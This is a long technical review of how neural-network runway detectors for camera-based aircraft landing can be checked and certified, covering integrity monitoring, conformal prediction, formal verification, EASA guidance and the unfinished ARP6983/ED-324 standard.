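The calibration test compares predicted probabilities with actual frequencies. For example, the true coordinate should fall below the network's 90% mark in 90% of cases. Passing this test is not enough, because a forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is also calibrated. The team therefore also checked that the standard deviations were small, and found that they were typically about one pixel. The network was slightly overconfident, so Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing each standard deviation by about 20%.

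These results come from favourable conditions. The team split LARD's training images at random, and those images show only 32 runways, so the network had almost certainly trained on other pictures of every runway in the test. The team also cropped each image around the runway's known location, as if a perfect detector had already found it. Valentin and colleagues accept that the method still needs testing on real images.

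Engineers can also add error estimates to a network they have already trained. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) presents a way to do this and applies it to landing, where a Kalman filter uses the estimates to weight the camera measurements.

### Rejecting corners that do not fit the runway

A network can give a small σ for a badly wrong corner, especially on unfamiliar images. Valentin and colleagues therefore borrowed a check from satellite navigation called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can test whether their signals agree. Four runway corners supply eight measurements for six unknowns, which leaves two to spare. The check has four steps:

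1. Find the pose that best fits the predicted corners, giving more weight to corners with a small σ.
2. Project the surveyed corners into the image from that pose.
3. Subtract these from the predicted corners to get the residuals r, and compute S = Σ (r/σ)², with a correction for the fitting.
4. Reject the image if S is above a threshold t.

If the errors follow the predicted distributions, S follows a chi-squared distribution with 8 − 6 = 2 degrees of freedom. The probability of rejecting a good image is then

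P(S > t) = e^(−t/2)

A threshold of 9.2 rejects 1% of good images, which at 30 images per second means a false alarm about every three seconds. Raising the threshold to 23 cuts the rate to one in 100,000 images, or roughly one an hour. But if every σ should be 20% larger, the same threshold rejects about one good image in 3,000.

Standard deviations that are too large instead shrink S, so the check misses more faults. Valentin and colleagues call slight underconfidence the safer error because, they say, it keeps the check sensitive, but their own account of the formula implies that it makes the check less sensitive.

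In one example, the network placed the far end of a runway 184 m too close. The team introduced a similar error for all the validation images, and the resulting values of S were clearly separate from the normal ones. This is good evidence that the check catches large errors of this kind, but the paper gives no miss rate for smaller ones.

The check can miss correlated errors. If all four corners shift one pixel the same way, a slightly rotated camera explains the shift almost perfectly, and S barely changes. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check gets weaker as the corner errors become more correlated, and that it cannot work at all when they are perfectly correlated. It could also miss the parallel-runway mistakes in Öman Lundin and colleagues' simulations, because if the neighbouring runway has the same dimensions, its corners fit a plausible pose hundreds of metres to the side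 of the true one.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes other runtime monitors, which check a box's position and proportions and check for objects that suddenly appear between frames. These checks could catch a detector that jumps to the parallel runway halfway through an approach, but probably not one that follows the wrong runway from the start.

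### How wrong an accepted position can be

Passing the check does not say how large the remaining error might be. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculate a limit that the true error should exceed only with a chosen small probability, even if one corner is faulty and the check has missed it. If this protection level is larger than the error the operation can tolerate, the system declares itself unavailable. For each direction, the formula is

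protection level = g · λ + k · σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the computed position, and k depends on the accepted risk. The first term covers missed faults, where λ measures how large a fault the check could plausibly miss and g converts that size into metres for the most damaging single-corner fault.

The team simulated a 50 m wide runway with errors of one pixel and an accepted risk of one in 100,000. From 2 km away, the protection level was over 700 m along the track and between 24 and 52 m sideways and vertically. The whole glideslope range is only about ±24 m at that distance, so these bounds are too loose to guide a landing.

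The limits are much smaller if other sensors supply the aircraft's pitch, roll and yaw. At 2 km, they were then below 140 m along the track, about 2.5 m sideways and about 6 m vertically. However, this calculation treats the supplied angles as exact, and a pitch error of 0.1 degrees corresponds to about 3.5 m of height at 2 km. Increasing the number of points from four to 20 also reduced the along-track limit at 1 km from over 400 m to about 32 m.

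The weakest input is the probability that a corner is faulty. Satellite operators have years of fault records, but nobody has comparable records for neural networks. Bruvik and colleagues assume that each corner fails independently in one of every 10,000 images. Two of the four would then fail together in about six images per 100 million, which is rare enough to ignore.

But independence is doubtful, because the misplaced runway end in the earlier paper involved two corners at once, and a single shadow or worn marking could cause such an error. With four corners, the method can guarantee a limit only for single-corner faults. It needs at least five points to cover faults in two corners at once. Bruvik and colleagues leave measuring the real fault rate to future work.

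### Boxes with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction does not need the errors to follow a bell curve. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies it to two versions of the YOLO detector trained on LARD. Several of its authors work at Airbus.

The method starts with a finished detector and a calibration set, which is a collection of labelled images not used in training. For each side of the box, the software records how far the true runway extends beyond the predicted edge. It then picks a margin that would have been enough in nearly all cases and adds it to every future box. If α is the tolerated share of failures, each side may fail in a share α/4 of cases, so the four sides together fail in at most α. The guarantee is

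P(true box lies inside the enlarged box) ≥ 1 − α

Zouzou and colleagues set α to 0.3, which should give coverage of at least 70%. They measured coverage of 73.9% to 77.1% across the two detectors and two ways of enlarging the boxes. The margins averaged 7 to 12 pixels per side, and the boxes grew by 11% to 16% in linear size.

Coverage matters because the next stage looks for corners only inside the box, a design that Bougacha and colleagues also use. The original detectors scored 97% and 98% on the usual metric, mean average precision. When Zouzou and colleagues also required each box to contain the whole runway, the scores fell to about 1%, because the boxes nearly always cut off a sliver of it. Enlarging the boxes raised the scores to between 53% and 57%.

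A 70% guarantee is far too low for landing. A smaller α is possible, but this method needs at least 4/α − 1 calibration images. For a failure rate of one in a million, that is about four million independent images.

The guarantee also assumes that the calibration images and the images in operation are exchangeable, which roughly means that they behave like random draws from one pool. Calibrating in clear daylight and then flying into fog breaks this assumption. In the experiment, both sets of images seem to have come from LARD's test set, so the measured coverage confirms that the method works when its assumption holds but is little evidence of how it would perform in unfamiliar conditions. Zouzou and colleagues state that the guarantee depends on this assumption and suggest combining conformal prediction with other methods, such as an ensemble, in which disagreement between several separately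 trained networks indicates uncertainty.

Even when the assumption holds, the guaranteed rate is an average over all images. Coverage could be 90% close to the runway and 50% far out and still average 70%, or all the failures could occur on the same few approaches. The margins also don't help when the detector misses the runway completely.

### Proving that small image changes do no harm

Formal verification mathematically checks a system's behaviour for every input in a defined set, including untested ones. *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (Kouvaros, Leofante et al., 2023) applies it to a neural network developed by Boeing. The network has 75 layers and about two million weights, and finds 16 points on the runway and its markings in greyscale images of 112 by 112 pixels.

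The team started from a real input image and defined a range of changes to it. The property to prove was that all 16 points stay on exactly the same pixels for every change in that range. A brightness change adds the same amount to every pixel, and a contrast change multiplies them all by the same factor. Noise can change each pixel independently.

Their program, Venus, calculates the range of values that each unit in the network can take. A typical unit passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If a unit's range includes both, Venus splits the problem into two simpler cases. Each split can double the number of cases, which is why large networks are hard to verify. The team tried 20 images, with a limit of three hours for each problem.

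| Change | Largest range proved for all 20 images | Widest range tried | Outcome at the widest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.00005 | ±0.05 | 16 proved, 4 counterexamples |
| Contrast | ±0.005 | ±0.05 | 18 proved, 2 counterexamples |
| Noise | ±0.00000001 | ±0.001 | 0 proved, 8 counterexamples, 12 unfinished |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one brightness step of an ordinary camera is about 0.004. The noise that Venus could prove harmless for all 20 images is hundreds of thousands of times smaller, so no such camera could record it. The brightness proofs are more useful because they cover changes of ±0.05, or about 13 steps in either direction. Engineers can also use the counterexamples, many of which look identical to the original image, to fix weaknesses before a flight.

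The property concerns stability rather than accuracy, so if the network puts a corner in the wrong place on the original image, a successful proof shows that it will keep doing so. The proofs also cover only changes to those 20 images. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) criticises the study for leaving out pose estimation and for considering only very slight changes. Kouvaros had already named much the same gaps in *Paper on verification of key point detection accepted at KR2023* (2023), an interview with SAIL, his research group at Imperial College London. He listed larger networks, realistic changes to the scene and properties of the whole system as future work. The paper also proposes runtime checks where proofs cannot scale.

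Scale is still a problem for formal proofs. *VerifIoU* (2024) computes how far image changes can shift a predicted runway box, using 40 synthetic clear-weather images of one airport in Reykjavík. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) covers changes of perspective, which are closer to what happens in flight. But its runway test uses images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and the network only has to decide whether a runway is present.

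### Proving a property of the whole landing loop

Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, included the aircraft's motion in the proof. Their network, which has two layers of 128 units, is a controller rather than a runway detector. It turns an image directly into a command to pitch the nose up or down.

The images are black and white, 16 by 16 pixels, and show only the two long edges of the runway. Because geometry fully determines such an image, Santa Cruz and Shoukry could write the camera as a neural network with weights set by hand. They joined it to the controller's network to form a single network that computes the command from the aircraft's position. They then divided the possible views into 4,096 cells, calculated how much the command could safely vary within a cell, and used an existing verifier to check that it stayed within that limit.

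They proved that the aircraft does not enter one particular unsafe state, 200 m up and 800 m along the runway axis with a pitch angle of 57 degrees, within 20 steps, or two seconds of flight. In principle the method could also express the requirement that the aircraft touches down before the runway ends, but they did not test this. Verification took an average of 76 seconds per cell, so all 4,096 cells would take about three and a half days. The published timings cover 100 random cells and the first 500.

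In the proof, only the aircraft's movement changes the image. The model has no shadows, glare, worn paint or second runway, and the simulated aircraft flies at a constant 25 m/s, always pointing along the runway, without wind. Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledge that they cannot yet handle image noise or wind, and that adding pixels makes the method much slower. For each runway edge, their camera network needs 68 units per pixel, which is about 17,000 for a 16 by 16 image and would be 71 million for the 1,024 by 1,024 images in LARD 2.0.

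### When a conventional fallback is possible

A safety net pairs a neural network with a conventional lookup table that takes over wherever the network is known to be wrong. This avoids having to prove anything about the network's inner workings. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) studied this approach for collision avoidance in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. The system uses no camera. It takes the relative position and motion of another aircraft and advises the pilot to turn, climb or descend.

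In this case, engineers have already computed the right answers and stored them in a table, but the table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, and current avionics have a few hundred megabytes. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center trained small networks to reproduce simplified public versions of the table. They then checked every entry and stored the ones the networks got wrong in a smaller table. The software checks this smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

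The networks reproduced 99.65% of the entries for turning advice and 97.77% for climbing and descending. With their correction tables, the two systems take up about 5 and 223 MiB respectively. The correction tables make every answer on the grid correct by construction, so a worse network would only need a larger table.

The guarantee holds only at the grid points. Real encounters rarely fall on the grid, so the software rounds each one to the nearest entry. The horizontal table has 41 values for the other aircraft's bearing, so if they are evenly spaced, the rounded bearing can be off by up to 4.5 degrees. The original system interpolates between entries instead. Christensen and colleagues say they departed from it deliberately, and they leave guarantees between grid points to future work.

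Nobody could build such a table for a runway detector. Even at 16 by 16 pixels, there are 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible black-and-white images, and no list of correct answers exists for real images. A landing system needs another kind of fallback, such as an ILS, a satellite position or a pilot who abandons the approach and climbs away.

When the camera is the only source of position, the system or the pilot has to notice a fault in time to abandon the approach. Doing so keeps the aircraft safe for the moment, but it still needs enough fuel to reach an airport where it can land by other means.

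## The certification gaps and the arguments offered to close them

Airbus said in 2020 that it had not begun to develop a product from ATTOL, and in June 2026 it still considered certification far off. Nothing public suggests that Airbus has applied for approval of a vision-based landing system, or that a regulator has refused it. An applicant would also have had no finished standard to follow. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), from the American standards body SAE International, examined whether existing standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems suit machine learning, and outlined what a new one would need.

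Regulators, companies and universities have also proposed ways to close the certification gaps. Most of these proposals keep the existing rules for the aircraft, its computers and its ordinary software, and require new evidence only for the learned component.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA calls this new evidence "learning assurance". Its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, 2024) defines the term as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The learned component must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise well enough to new data, and be robust.

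EASA developed the idea with Daedalean, the company with a landing system for smaller aircraft, in two joint reports in 2020 and 2021. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and tests coming up the right. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, describe how EASA and Daedalean joined two Vs into a W:

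1. Engineers write requirements for the learned component and for its data.
2. They collect and check the data, train a network, and repeat until it performs well enough on a development computer. This completes the first V.
3. They convert the trained network into a program for the aircraft's computer.
4. They test that program against the requirements, much as they would test any other software. This completes the second V.

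The W sets the order of the work but not how much evidence is enough. EASA admits that it has no accepted methods yet for some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels of criticality, so it will initially accept no learned component at design assurance level A or B. A runway detector that guides an airliner to touchdown would probably belong at one of those levels, so Airbus could not get it approved under this guidance, however good its evidence.

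Two 2023 papers from Xwing, a San Francisco company that was developing an autonomous cargo aircraft, try to turn the W into a practical procedure. In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues use the example of a camera that detects other aircraft, but say the same reasoning applies to runways. Durand and colleagues, one of whom was at Stanford, extend the framework to landing.

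### Turning "recognise the runway" into a requirement

Testing whether a network "recognises a runway" requires a definition of failure. Gariel and colleagues separate runtime requirements, such as speed and memory use, which conventional methods can handle, from performance requirements. For performance, they use mean average precision, the usual detection score, and add maximum rates of missed and false detections, both overall and in particular situations. The separate limits matter because an overall score can hide weaker performance in some situations. In their own small trial, the detector had an average precision of 79% on 379 test images, but when they sorted the images into four distance bands, precision was lower at longer range.

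Durand and colleagues start from the consequences of failure instead. Their hazard analysis, which they call notional, classes "runway not detected" as a major failure. That puts the detector at Level C, with an allowance of one failure in 10,000 approaches. The usual limit for a major failure is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. For a five-hour flight with one approach, that is one failure in 20,000 approaches, half the rate they allow. They do not explain the difference.

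The choice of failure matters more than the number. When a detector finds no runway, the system can at least register that it has no position from the camera. When the detector puts the runway in the wrong place with high confidence, the aircraft may steer towards it. The same hazard analysis classes an erroneous latitude as hazardous and allows it only once in ten million approaches, but it has no entry for a misplaced runway.

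A usable requirement would have to limit both kinds of failure, in units that matter for steering. It might limit how often the localizer deviation can be wrong by more than 0.1 degrees for longer than two seconds. Engineers cannot derive such a figure from detection scores, because a detector can score well and still misjudge the distance by kilometres.

### Showing that the images represent real operations

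A test score indicates how the system will perform in future landings only if the test images resemble those landings. Gariel and colleagues ask the applicant to list every external condition the system may meet, with its expected frequency, and to collect images in similar proportions. The applicant then sets aside a certification dataset that the developers never use. Ideally an independent party collects it, and at minimum it comes from separate flights.

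Durand and colleagues add a strict procedure in which a certification team receives each new batch of images first, keeps some for the final test, and releases the rest to the developers. The team never splits images from the same landing between the test set and the developers' set. Later it runs the finished network on the hidden images and returns only the results. This protects well against developers tuning a network to its test, and it takes little extra work.

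It is harder to show that the list of conditions is complete and that the images cover it. The runway sign classifier of Dmitriev and colleagues, the camera system that reads airport signs, is a useful example because its data requirements are explicit. The images must cover three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each of distance, height and sideways offset. Software tags every image and links it to the requirements it serves, which restores some of the traceability that neural networks lose.

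But these requirements have 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 possible combinations, and the tagged set has 552 images. At least 744 combinations therefore have no image, even though each individual condition has some. A detector could work in snow and work at dusk but fail in snow at dusk. A smaller problem is that the four weather categories add up to 480 images, so 72 seem to have no weather tag.

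Durand and colleagues also recommend two statistical indicators from FAA research. R² measures how well a model fits its data, and S² is supposed to show whether the training data cover the model's operating range. But they acknowledge that the FAA approach so far works only for a single neuron without an activation function, the step that lets a network represent more than a straight line.

Their most practical idea is "healthy" overfitting, which means training the network on every runway at the 65 airports Xwing's cargo airline served and at the alternate airports. The aircraft would then never need to land on a runway that was absent from the training data. A narrower claim needs less evidence, and Airbus could do something similar by seeking approval for one group of runways at a time. With nearly 4,000 airports to cover, this would be slow. It would also delay or rule out use at the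 remote airstrips where a camera would be most useful, and each resurfaced or repainted runway might need new images.

### Limiting the errors on untested cases

The 3,488 real images in Durand and colleagues' certification set come from only nine flights. If each flight counts as one trial, nine flights without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 28%, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure.

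They fill the gap with simulation and a method called Bayesian safety validation. It describes each test case by a set of conditions x, and gives each x a probability density p(x) according to how often it should occur. The failure probability is then

P(fail) = ∫ F(x) p(x) dx

where F(x) is 1 if the detector fails under those conditions and 0 if it succeeds. Computing F everywhere would take too many simulations, so the software tests a few points and fits a surface that estimates the chance of failure at all the others. It uses that surface to choose the next points, looking for the boundary between success and failure, and repeats the process. Because it treats the network as a black box, the method works for networks far too large for formal proofs.

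In Durand and colleagues' example, x has only two dimensions, the distance to the runway and the angle of the descent path. After 33 rounds, the estimated failure rate was 5.8 × 10⁻³, or one failure in about 170 cases, which is 58 times the allowed rate. They deliberately stopped early to show what an applicant could do next. One option is to use the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where they say it could meet the requirement. The same kind of network had scored 0.99 out of 1 for its runway corners on the validation images, so a nearly perfect detection score does not guarantee an acceptable failure rate.

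The estimate depends on several assumptions that would be hard to defend for an airliner:

- **The two dimensions describe the case fully.** At the same distance and angle, a detector may succeed at one airport and fail at another.
- **Failures form connected regions.** A fitted surface can find a boundary such as "fails beyond 2.5 miles". It can easily miss an isolated failure that a particular shadow causes.
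- **The distances have the right frequencies.** The example draws them from half of a bell curve that peaks at the runway, so about 82% of cases lie within 2 nautical miles. An aircraft at constant speed spends half of its last 4 miles beyond that point. Counting by time would give the outer half nearly three times as much weight.
- **The simulated images are realistic.** Durand and colleagues say that flight tests must validate the simulator, and suggest flying some of the cases that the method picks out.

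Another problem is that the requirement is per approach, but the calculation gives the probability that one randomly chosen view of a runway causes a failure. Every approach passes through all the distances, so a detector that always fails between 3 and 4 miles out fails on every approach, even though that region contributes only a few percent to the average. Whether this is dangerous depends on how long each failure lasts and what the rest of the system does meanwhile, so estimating a failure rate per landing requires simulating whole approaches.

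### Tracing behaviour when code coverage says little

Gariel and colleagues replace the usual links between requirements and lines of code with a record of everything that shaped the network. The network's output depends on the training code, the initial weights, the training data, the code that runs the finished network, and the input image. All but the image are fixed before flight. Their tools store a version of each of the four fixed items and compute a digital fingerprint that changes if a file is altered. Engineers can use these records to retrain the network and get a byte-for-byte identical file.

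Durand and colleagues consider much of this unnecessary for certification. They say the applicant must be able to trace the network's structure, its weights and the certification dataset. They regard keeping track of the training data as good practice, but think regulators could judge the finished network by testing it, as they do with hardware. Durand and colleagues explicitly choose not to open the "black box", and regard explanations of a network's inner workings as useful for debugging but not for approval. EASA, by contrast, wants developers to open the box "as much as practicable", and treats explainability as a property that any safety-related AI system should have.

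The black-box approach has an advantage, because even a perfect training record would not explain why the network placed a corner where it did. But if regulators ignore how the network was made, they must rely entirely on test data, which are too few by a factor of thousands. Training records also matter after an incident. If a detector misses a snow-covered runway, investigators need to know whether the training set lacked such images or contained mislabelled ones, since the remedies differ. EASA's position is therefore safer for an airliner, even though current explanation methods would only partly satisfy it.

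### Rare conditions

Durand and colleagues include rare cases in the test set and weight them by how often they should occur. This is correct for calculating an average, but it makes the result depend on frequencies that nobody knows well. Suppose some combination of low sun and wet tarmac always makes the detector fail. If it occurs on one approach in 10,000, it alone accounts for the entire allowed failure rate. An applicant who estimated it at one in 100,000 would conclude that the system was well within the limit.

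Durand and colleagues randomly add blur, fog, rain, snow and sun flare to their training images. This probably makes the detector more robust, but real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and a simple image filter may not reproduce that. Gariel and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not directly address stability, the requirement that nearly identical images produce nearly identical outputs. They suggest testing with slightly altered images. Existing formal proofs cover only small changes to a few images.

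EASA distinguishes epistemic from aleatory uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as when a detector's training data includes no snow-covered runways, and more data can reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise or imprecise labels, and adding data cannot remove all of it.

EASA expects the system to recognize conditions outside its operational design domain and respond safely. This is simple if the domain is defined by a few measurements, such as height and speed, but EASA acknowledges that it is much harder with images. It suggests using a discriminator, a function that judges whether an image resembles the training data. If the discriminator is itself a trained network, it needs the same kinds of evidence as the detector, including evidence about rare conditions.

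### Matching the trained network to the one on board

Aircraft computers have less memory and tighter time limits than the machines engineers use to train neural networks. Tools that convert the networks for aircraft therefore merge layers, remove weights that matter little, or store weights with fewer digits. Each step can slightly change a network's output.

The gap between the original network and its converted version is the closest to being closed. Gariel and colleagues recommend measuring the converted network's performance or proving that it differs from the original by no more than an acceptable amount. Conventional tests can check its timing and memory use. If the program performs the same operations for every image, as many networks do, its running time is easier to predict than that of most software.

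Engineers should run both networks on the same images and compare every output, not just the average scores, because two networks can have the same average and make different mistakes. The tolerance should be well below one pixel, because far from the runway a one-pixel error can shift the distance estimate by hundreds of metres.

The conversion software is also a problem. Durand and colleagues say that developers can follow the usual DO-178C standard for the software that runs the network, but their examples of runtime libraries include NVIDIA's TensorRT and the open-source Apache TVM, which are general-purpose tools. An applicant would have to produce the missing evidence for such a tool, or test its output thoroughly enough that the evidence isn't needed. Dmitriev and colleagues propose testing the network and the final program side by side, but tested only the network themselves.

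### Why three sources of guidance may not be independent

A detector with a failure rate of one in 10,000 cannot land an airliner by itself. Durand and colleagues therefore put it in a system that takes guidance from an ILS, GPS and the camera. Within the camera branch, only the runway detector is learned. Conventional software does the rest, including tracking the runway corners from frame to frame and running a health monitor. The monitor checks the detector's confidence, whether the corners form a possible shape, whether the position has jumped, and whether this is the expected runway. The system also compares the camera's result with the ILS and GPS.

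This design is the most promising way to use an imperfect network. It also fits Airbus's stated aim in 2026 of an additional, independent source of position. The arithmetic looks excellent at first. Suppose that each source is badly wrong or unavailable on one approach in 10,000, so p = 10⁻⁴, and that guidance fails when two of the three fail together. There are three possible pairs, so if the failures are independent,

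P(system) ≈ 3p² = 3 × 10⁻⁸

This is below the limit of 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous failure, although each source alone is a thousand times worse than that limit.

Now suppose that a share β of the camera's failures have a cause that also disables a second source. The formula becomes

P(system) ≈ 3p² + βp

| Share of camera failures with a common cause (β) | Probability that guidance fails, per approach |
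|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

If just one camera failure in 100 has such a cause, the system fails over 30 times as often as the simple multiplication predicts. To stay within 10⁻⁷, β must be below about 0.07%. Nobody could show this by counting failures, because it would take about 4,300 recorded camera failures with no common cause among them. At one failure per 10,000 approaches, that means about 43 million approaches.

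Common causes of failure are easy to find in this design. The health monitor needs an estimate of where the runway should appear, and if that estimate comes from the GPS position, a GPS error can disable the camera too. Someone who transmits false satellite signals might shift the GPS position by several hundred metres. The detector would still find the right runway, but the monitor would reject it because it didn't match the estimate. This single fault would remove two sources, leaving a correct ILS and a wrong GPS position that disagree. At an airport without an ILS, only the wrong position would remain.

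Training can create a less obvious link between the sources. Acubed computed its image labels from the recorded position of its aircraft, so if the software used the wrong distance between the GPS antenna and the camera, the network could learn the error. If an airliner's GPS guidance contained the same mistake, the network and the GPS would agree and both be wrong. Also, if someone selects the wrong runway before the approach, all three sources may guide the aircraft to it.

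Durand and colleagues list many checks on the detector's output but do not analyse common causes of failure. Conventional aircraft safety assessment already includes this analysis, and EASA expects applicants to set independence requirements for systems with learned components too. For a camera system, the analysis means tracing every database, sensor, computer and training label that two sources share. The work is tedious but feasible, and it would probably reduce the system's failure rate more than another small improvement in the detector.

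### Daedalean's landing guidance and the runway sign classifier

Two projects outside Airbus show how far such arguments have got in practice. Daedalean's project is closer in function to Airbus's. After its reports with EASA, the company worked with the FAA to study neural-network landing guidance for general aviation, which is mostly small private aircraft. Dmitriev and colleagues describe the resulting FAA report as a practical assessment of the W-shaped process.

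EASA's concept paper, which uses Daedalean's system as a worked example, sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1, the lowest, the system supports the pilot, who makes the decisions. EASA's examples for Level 2A include a system that decides to continue an automatic landing while the pilot can still override it. A camera-based system that landed an airliner under a pilot's supervision would therefore belong at Level 2A or above, and would probably need a higher design assurance level than one that only shows guidance to the pilot.

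The runway sign classifier is further from landing, but Dmitriev and colleagues compare it with the existing software standards objective by objective. They had already built a Level D version with one network. To reach Level C, they added a second network with a different structure:

- A YOLOv2 network, built in MATLAB, learned from images made with the FlightGear simulator.
- A Faster R-CNN network, built in Python by a different person, learned from X-Plane images.
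- A safety monitor compares their outputs and blocks the result if they name different signs or draw boxes that overlap too little.

Each network needs only Level D evidence, and the combination is supposed to reach Level C. Dmitriev and colleagues examined 23 objectives that Level C adds to Level D. They met 14 directly and covered four by testing the network rather than the final program. For the remaining five, which include traceability and test coverage, they rely on the architecture. Nobody can trace the weights to requirements, but two networks built so differently should rarely make the same mistake, and the monitor should catch any mistake that only one of them makes.

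That is a reasonable argument, but Dmitriev and colleagues do not measure how often both networks are wrong together. Both learned from simulated images, and the data requirements name the same three airports. A real sign under a film of ice might be unlike anything in either network's training images. If each network were wrong on 1% of images and the errors were independent, both would be wrong on one image in 10,000. A test set of a few hundred images would be too small to distinguish that from a rate ten times higher.

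The monitor is also quite tolerant. It accepts two boxes if their intersection over union is at least 0.32, a threshold Dmitriev and colleagues chose to keep the output available more than 95% of the time. Two boxes of equal size pass even when one is shifted sideways by half its width. This matters little for reading a sign, but on a runway 45 m wide it would be an error of about 23 m. A landing system would need a much stricter threshold, which would block more good outputs.

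EASA's guidance may not allow the step from D to C. It forbids lowering the assurance level of items inside a learned component, although it allows different levels for separate learned components in the same system. The design's compliance could therefore depend on whether EASA counted the two networks as one component or two.

### The state of the rules in late 2026

EASA dates its first AI roadmap to February 2020. As Durand and colleagues summarise the plan, AI would assist crews from 2022 to 2025, work with them until 2030, and be fully autonomous from 2035. EASA's concept papers followed this order. The first, in December 2021, covered assistance to people, and Issue 02, in March 2024, added cooperation between people and AI. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03, which adds advanced automation, where a person may supervise remotely or not at all. Comments were due by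 12 August.

The concept papers set out what EASA is likely to expect from applicants, but they are not rules. EASA published its first rulemaking proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses by September. The proposal sets general standards for AI that assists people or cooperates with them. A second proposal will apply these standards to individual fields of aviation, so the detailed rules for equipment such as a landing camera are still to come.

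The industry standard is also unfinished. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been preparing it in a joint committee since 2019, as ARP6983 and ED-324. Staff from Airbus and Thales chair the European side. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, reports about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot and gives a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE had earlier listed the end of 2025.

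The standard missed both dates and was still unpublished on 2 October 2026, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026). Later that month, EUROCAE's official listing, *WG-114*, showed its status as "Draft" and its target date as 31 December 2026. Documents with supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027. Publication would not by itself let anyone certify a system, because such standards have no legal force until a regulator accepts them as a way to comply.

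The draft standard also has the same upper limit as EASA's guidance. As the committee presented it in 2025, the first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service, and only up to Level C. An applicant cannot use it if the hazard analysis calls for a higher level. It could therefore cover a camera that supplements an ILS or GPS, if the analysis supports Level C, but probably not one that guides an airliner to touchdown on its own. The committee has announced a second issue that will cover more kinds of machine learning, such as reinforcement learning, but did not mention any plan to go above Level C in its presentation.

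## How far the Airbus cases shaped French research on trustworthy AI

While Airbus was flying its demonstrators, France spent tens of millions of euros on research into AI that industry could trust in safety-critical systems. Airbus was a member of the main programmes, and much of the work took place in Toulouse, where the A350 made its automatic take-offs. Camera-based landing later became one of the main test problems in the programme closest to Airbus's landing work, but the documents don't show that ATTOL inspired the research. That programme took shape before ATTOL, and several industries set its agenda.

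### Which came first

DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning) is a project at IRT Saint Exupéry, a technology research institute in Toulouse. According to the institute's *DEEL project*, the project emerged in September 2017 because neural networks had become good enough for critical uses, such as autonomous vehicles, predictive maintenance and medical diagnosis, while their theoretical properties remained poorly understood.

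| Date | Airbus | French research |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | | DEEL emerges |
| March 2018 | | Partners in Québec join DEEL |
| June 2018 | ATTOL starts | |
| September 2018 | | DEEL begins work in France |
| April 2019 | | The Toulouse AI institute ANITI wins state backing and absorbs DEEL |
| December 2019 | First automatic take-offs | |
| June 2020 | ATTOL ends | First version of DEEL's certification white paper |
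| November 2020 | DragonFly starts | |
| January 2021 | | The national programme Confiance.ai starts |
| March 2021 | | DEEL publishes the white paper |
| 2023 | DragonFly's final tests | First LARD runway images |

ATTOL cannot have prompted the idea for DEEL, because ATTOL started nine months later. But Airbus's interest in the technology is older. In Imaging and Machine Vision Europe's *Airbus's edge AI vision could land jets without assistance, says R&D leader*, Gallas said the company had been exploring vision-based flight for over a decade. Airbus engineers may therefore have raised landing in the early discussions about DEEL, but the institute's account of the project's origins does not mention it.

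The dates make it more plausible that ATTOL influenced the white paper and Confiance.ai, but they cannot prove it. The programmes' membership, authors and contents are stronger evidence.

### Who ran the programmes and who paid

IRT Saint Exupéry reports that DEEL's first phase, from 2018 to 2023, had a budget of €30 million and 27 partners, 15 of them from industry. The French state contributed through its "Investing for the Future" programme. According to IRT Saint Exupéry's *DEEL Project* (2021), the aim was to give companies, "in a short time", tools for securing and certifying critical systems that contain AI. Airbus staff worked in DEEL's core team alongside people from Continental, Renault and Thales Alenia Space.

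The Québec side of the project had different industrial backers. *DEEL*, from IID, an AI institute at Laval University, describes a C$6.7 million investment shared between public bodies and four companies: Thales, CAE, Bombardier and Bell. Aerospace companies other than Airbus were evidently willing to pay for the same kind of research.

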